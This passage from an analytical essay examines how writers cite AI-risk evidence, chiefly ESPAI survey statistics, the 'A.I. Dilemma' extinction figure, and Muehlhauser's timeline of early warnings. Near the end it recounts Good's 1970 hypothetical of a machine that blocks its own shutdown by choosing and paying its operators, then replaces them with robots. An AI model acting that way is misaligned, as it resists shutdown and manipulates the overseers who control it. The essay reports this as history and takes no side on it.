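*An International Agreement* comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the non-profit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. It correctly reports the 38% as a share of respondents, and its introduction acknowledges that "experts differ". But it omits a figure from the same survey that would support its claim much better. Of the 1,322 people who answered the question about Russell's argument on machines with the wrong goals, 86% said it described at least a moderately important problem, and only 5% said it was not a real problem. Someone can consider a problem important without expecting a catastrophe, but the paper asserts only that the threat is significant and "should be addressed". The 86% comes close to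 supporting that, although people who didn't respond may hold different views.

Dafoe and Russell used their list only to show Etzioni that people can point to a risk without thinking it imminent. They added that, to their knowledge, none of the four had ever called superintelligent AI imminent. Good is nearly a counterexample, since in 1962 he guessed it would arrive in 1978. The list is otherwise accurate, but it becomes misleading when later writers cite it for what AI researchers in general believed, because two of the four weren't AI researchers and the list leaves out Samuel, who was one and disagreed.

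### "The A.I. Dilemma"

The best-known statistic about AI researchers' fears comes from a talk that Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, founders of the Center for Humane Technology, gave on 9 March 2023. According to Harris's website, half of all AI researchers see "a 10% or greater chance" of human extinction because people fail to control AI. Harris and Raskin compared the rush to release AI to boarding an untested aeroplane. In the version of this comparison that spread, half the engineers who built the plane see a 10% chance that it will crash.

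The statistic comes from the 2022 round of ESPAI, and specifically from the question about human inability to control AI.

| Group | People | Share of those contacted |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers AI Impacts contacted | About 4,271 | 100% |
| Those who answered at least part of the survey | 738 | 17% |
| Those who answered the question about control | 162 | 3.8% |
| Those who gave at least 10% | 81 | 1.9% |

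Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, fact-checked the claim in a blog post that spring. She traced it to these few answers and was unconvinced by the survey. In May, Sundin, who writes as "The Angry Optimist", made the same complaint more bluntly, calling the claim a factoid and saying that the question had a 4% response rate.

The count is right, but 4% is not a response rate, because AI Impacts never put this question to all 4,271 people, or even to all 738. It showed each question to a random part of the sample so the survey could cover more subjects. Grace explained this in October 2025, in a reply to critics that doesn't name Mitchell or Sundin, and admitted that the original write-up had been terse. In the 2023 round, on average, 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it. If the 2022 round was similar, almost nobody who saw the question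 about control skipped it.

A random sample of 162 is small but still informative. For a result of 50%, the true share among researchers willing to take the survey was probably between 42% and 58%. In the 2023 round, 661 people were asked the same question, and the median answer was again 10%. Mitchell and Sundin's doubt that respondents represented the profession is better supported, because 83% of the people contacted never responded. Grace cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, and notes that specialists such as scientists tend to respond less. A response rate of 17% is therefore not unusual, but the sample could still be biased.

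The survey question covered disempowerment as well as extinction, but Harris and Raskin mentioned only extinction, a problem that a larger sample would not have fixed. Grace lists the question's wording among the survey's real limitations, since some respondents wrote in dangers other than extinction. She says that shortening the results to a "risk of extinction" can mislead.

Harris and Raskin also used the question with the higher median answer. Another 149 people estimated the chance of AI causing the same outcomes for any reason, and their median was 5%. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* suggests that the difference may be due to chance, because different people answered the two questions and the median was close to the divide between 5% and 10%. Of the 162 people who answered the first question, 81 were on each side of that divide, so if one person had answered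 5% instead of 10%, fewer than half would have answered 10% or more.

The statistic changed further as people repeated it. Max Tegmark left out the part about control when he wrote in *Time* that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% risk of AI wiping out humanity. In a television interview with Lester Holt, transcribed in *Video Link*, the figure was "nearly half", which fits the 48% from the question about extremely bad outcomes better than the 50% from the question about control. A summary of the talk, *The A.I. Dilemma (9th of March, 2023)*, drops the words "or greater". Yuval Noah Harari, in a *New York Times* article, attributed the figure to over 700 "top academics", more than four times the number who had answered the question.

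Sundin also objects to the aeroplane comparison. Nobody had built a superintelligence or knew how to, so he thinks asking researchers about its dangers was like asking the Wright brothers in 1903 about the safety of jumbo jets. This is a good reason to distrust the number, but it doesn't show that superintelligence is safe. Passengers would still have reason to worry if their plane's designers couldn't estimate the risk.

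An accurate but still alarming version would be that, in a 2022 survey with a 17% response rate, half of the 162 machine-learning researchers who answered one question put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment through loss of control at 10% or more.

### Whose worry, and about what

Company heads and philosophers are sometimes cited as "experts" in place of researchers. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* states that many experts expect AI to be able to automate most human tasks soon, and cites Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Yoshua Bengio. Altman and Amodei run AI companies. Elsewhere the paper draws on Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, and on an online encyclopedia.

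Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that influential figures had "echoed for years" Evan Hubinger's warning about extinction, and names Geoffrey Hinton, Elon Musk and Amodei. Axios fairly calls them "AI's most influential figures", but "AI researchers" would not obviously include Musk. The period is also short, since Hinton began warning in 2023 and Amodei's estimate dates from 2025.

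Journalists also report a survey's median as if the whole field had agreed on it. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* reports that "the leading AI scientists" see a 5% chance that AI will become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity. The 5% is a median of individual answers, many of which were 0% or more than 10%. The article also combines separate survey questions. The 5% came from questions that didn't mention control, while the question about uncontrollable AI had a median of 10%.

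*AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a web page accompanying *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky co-wrote, reports its numbers more carefully. It gives the 48% from 2022 as a share of respondents, but calls them conference attendees when they were paper authors. It infers that concern is widespread in the field. It also quotes Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, on the danger of disempowerment or extinction. Sutskever is an AI researcher by any definition, but the quotation dates from 2023, so it isn't evidence of what researchers thought before then.

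Nearly all these sources are about extinction, and none of the four passages in the first table concerns exploitation. The Time essay comes closest, suggesting that an AI system might use language to influence people. A writer who cites the ESPAI figures or the Statement on AI Risk to show a fear of *exploitation* is therefore citing evidence of a different fear. The mistake is easy to miss because both fears involve a superintelligence that harms people, but Minsky's theorem-proving machine, for example, would have no use for people beyond their atoms.

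### Muehlhauser's timeline

*AI Risk & Opportunity*, which Muehlhauser posted on the forum LessWrong as lukeprog (2012), gives a timeline of early ideas about AI as a catastrophic risk, with a quotation for most of them. Writers can easily find old warnings there. The timeline is a useful guide to where the ideas came from, but a poor source for what AI researchers believed.

Muehlhauser called the timeline incomplete and included only significant new ideas up to 1993. That rule excludes people who repeated an idea or rejected it, so Samuel doesn't appear. Of the thirteen dated entries, four begin with a play or a work of fiction and three with Good. Only the entries for Turing and Hans Moravec begin with an AI researcher. The timeline omits Wiener's 1960 article and lists the idea that a machine might follow its orders with terrible results under a 1947 science-fiction story by Jack Williamson.

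Some of the quotations also read differently because they were cut short. The extract from Turing ends just before he mentions Butler's novel *Erewhon*, a clue that he may have been half joking. The extract from Moravec begins with intelligent machines that "threaten our existence" and gives no sign that he looked forward to them as humanity's descendants. A paper that took both quotations from the timeline would present both men as worried.

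One passage in the timeline fits a claim about exploitation better than the usual citations do. In 1970 Good explained why people might not be able to stop an ultraintelligent machine by cutting its power. The machine could recommend its own operators, suggest paying them well, and pick older men "who would not be worried about losing their jobs". Later it could replace them with robots. The men would benefit, so it is debatable whether the machine would be taking *unfair* advantage of them, but it would be using their circumstances to protect itself. Good also wanted somebody to start an association to study the subject, which suggests that he knew of none.

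### Sources that fit the sentence

Each version of the claim needs a different source.

| Version | Source that supports it |
|---|---|
| A few eminent scientists warned long ago that people might lose control of machines | Turing's 1951 talk and Wiener's 1960 article, quoted from the originals |
| Some AI researchers discussed the risk of a takeover in 1972 | Powell's history of the Serbelloni meeting, and Michie's poll of 67 computer scientists |
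| Since 2016, the typical AI researcher who answered a survey has seen a small chance of an outcome as bad as extinction | The 2016, 2022 and 2023 rounds of ESPAI |
| Most AI researchers who answered a survey think machines with the wrong goals are an important problem | The 2023 round of ESPAI |
| Many employees of leading AI companies see a real risk of losing control of AI | *Pacing the Frontier*, from July 2026 |
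| Some AI researchers have warned that a superintelligence might use or manipulate people for its own ends | *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, from 2025 |
| AI researchers have long worried that superintelligent systems would exploit humans | None of these |

The citations don't support the last version of the claim because its parts need different evidence. The old sources are mostly about control, the surveys start too late to support "long", and the 2025 paper gives its authors' views. McCarthy's 1972 letter about the reward button is old and comes close to describing exploitation, but it is one researcher's private letter.
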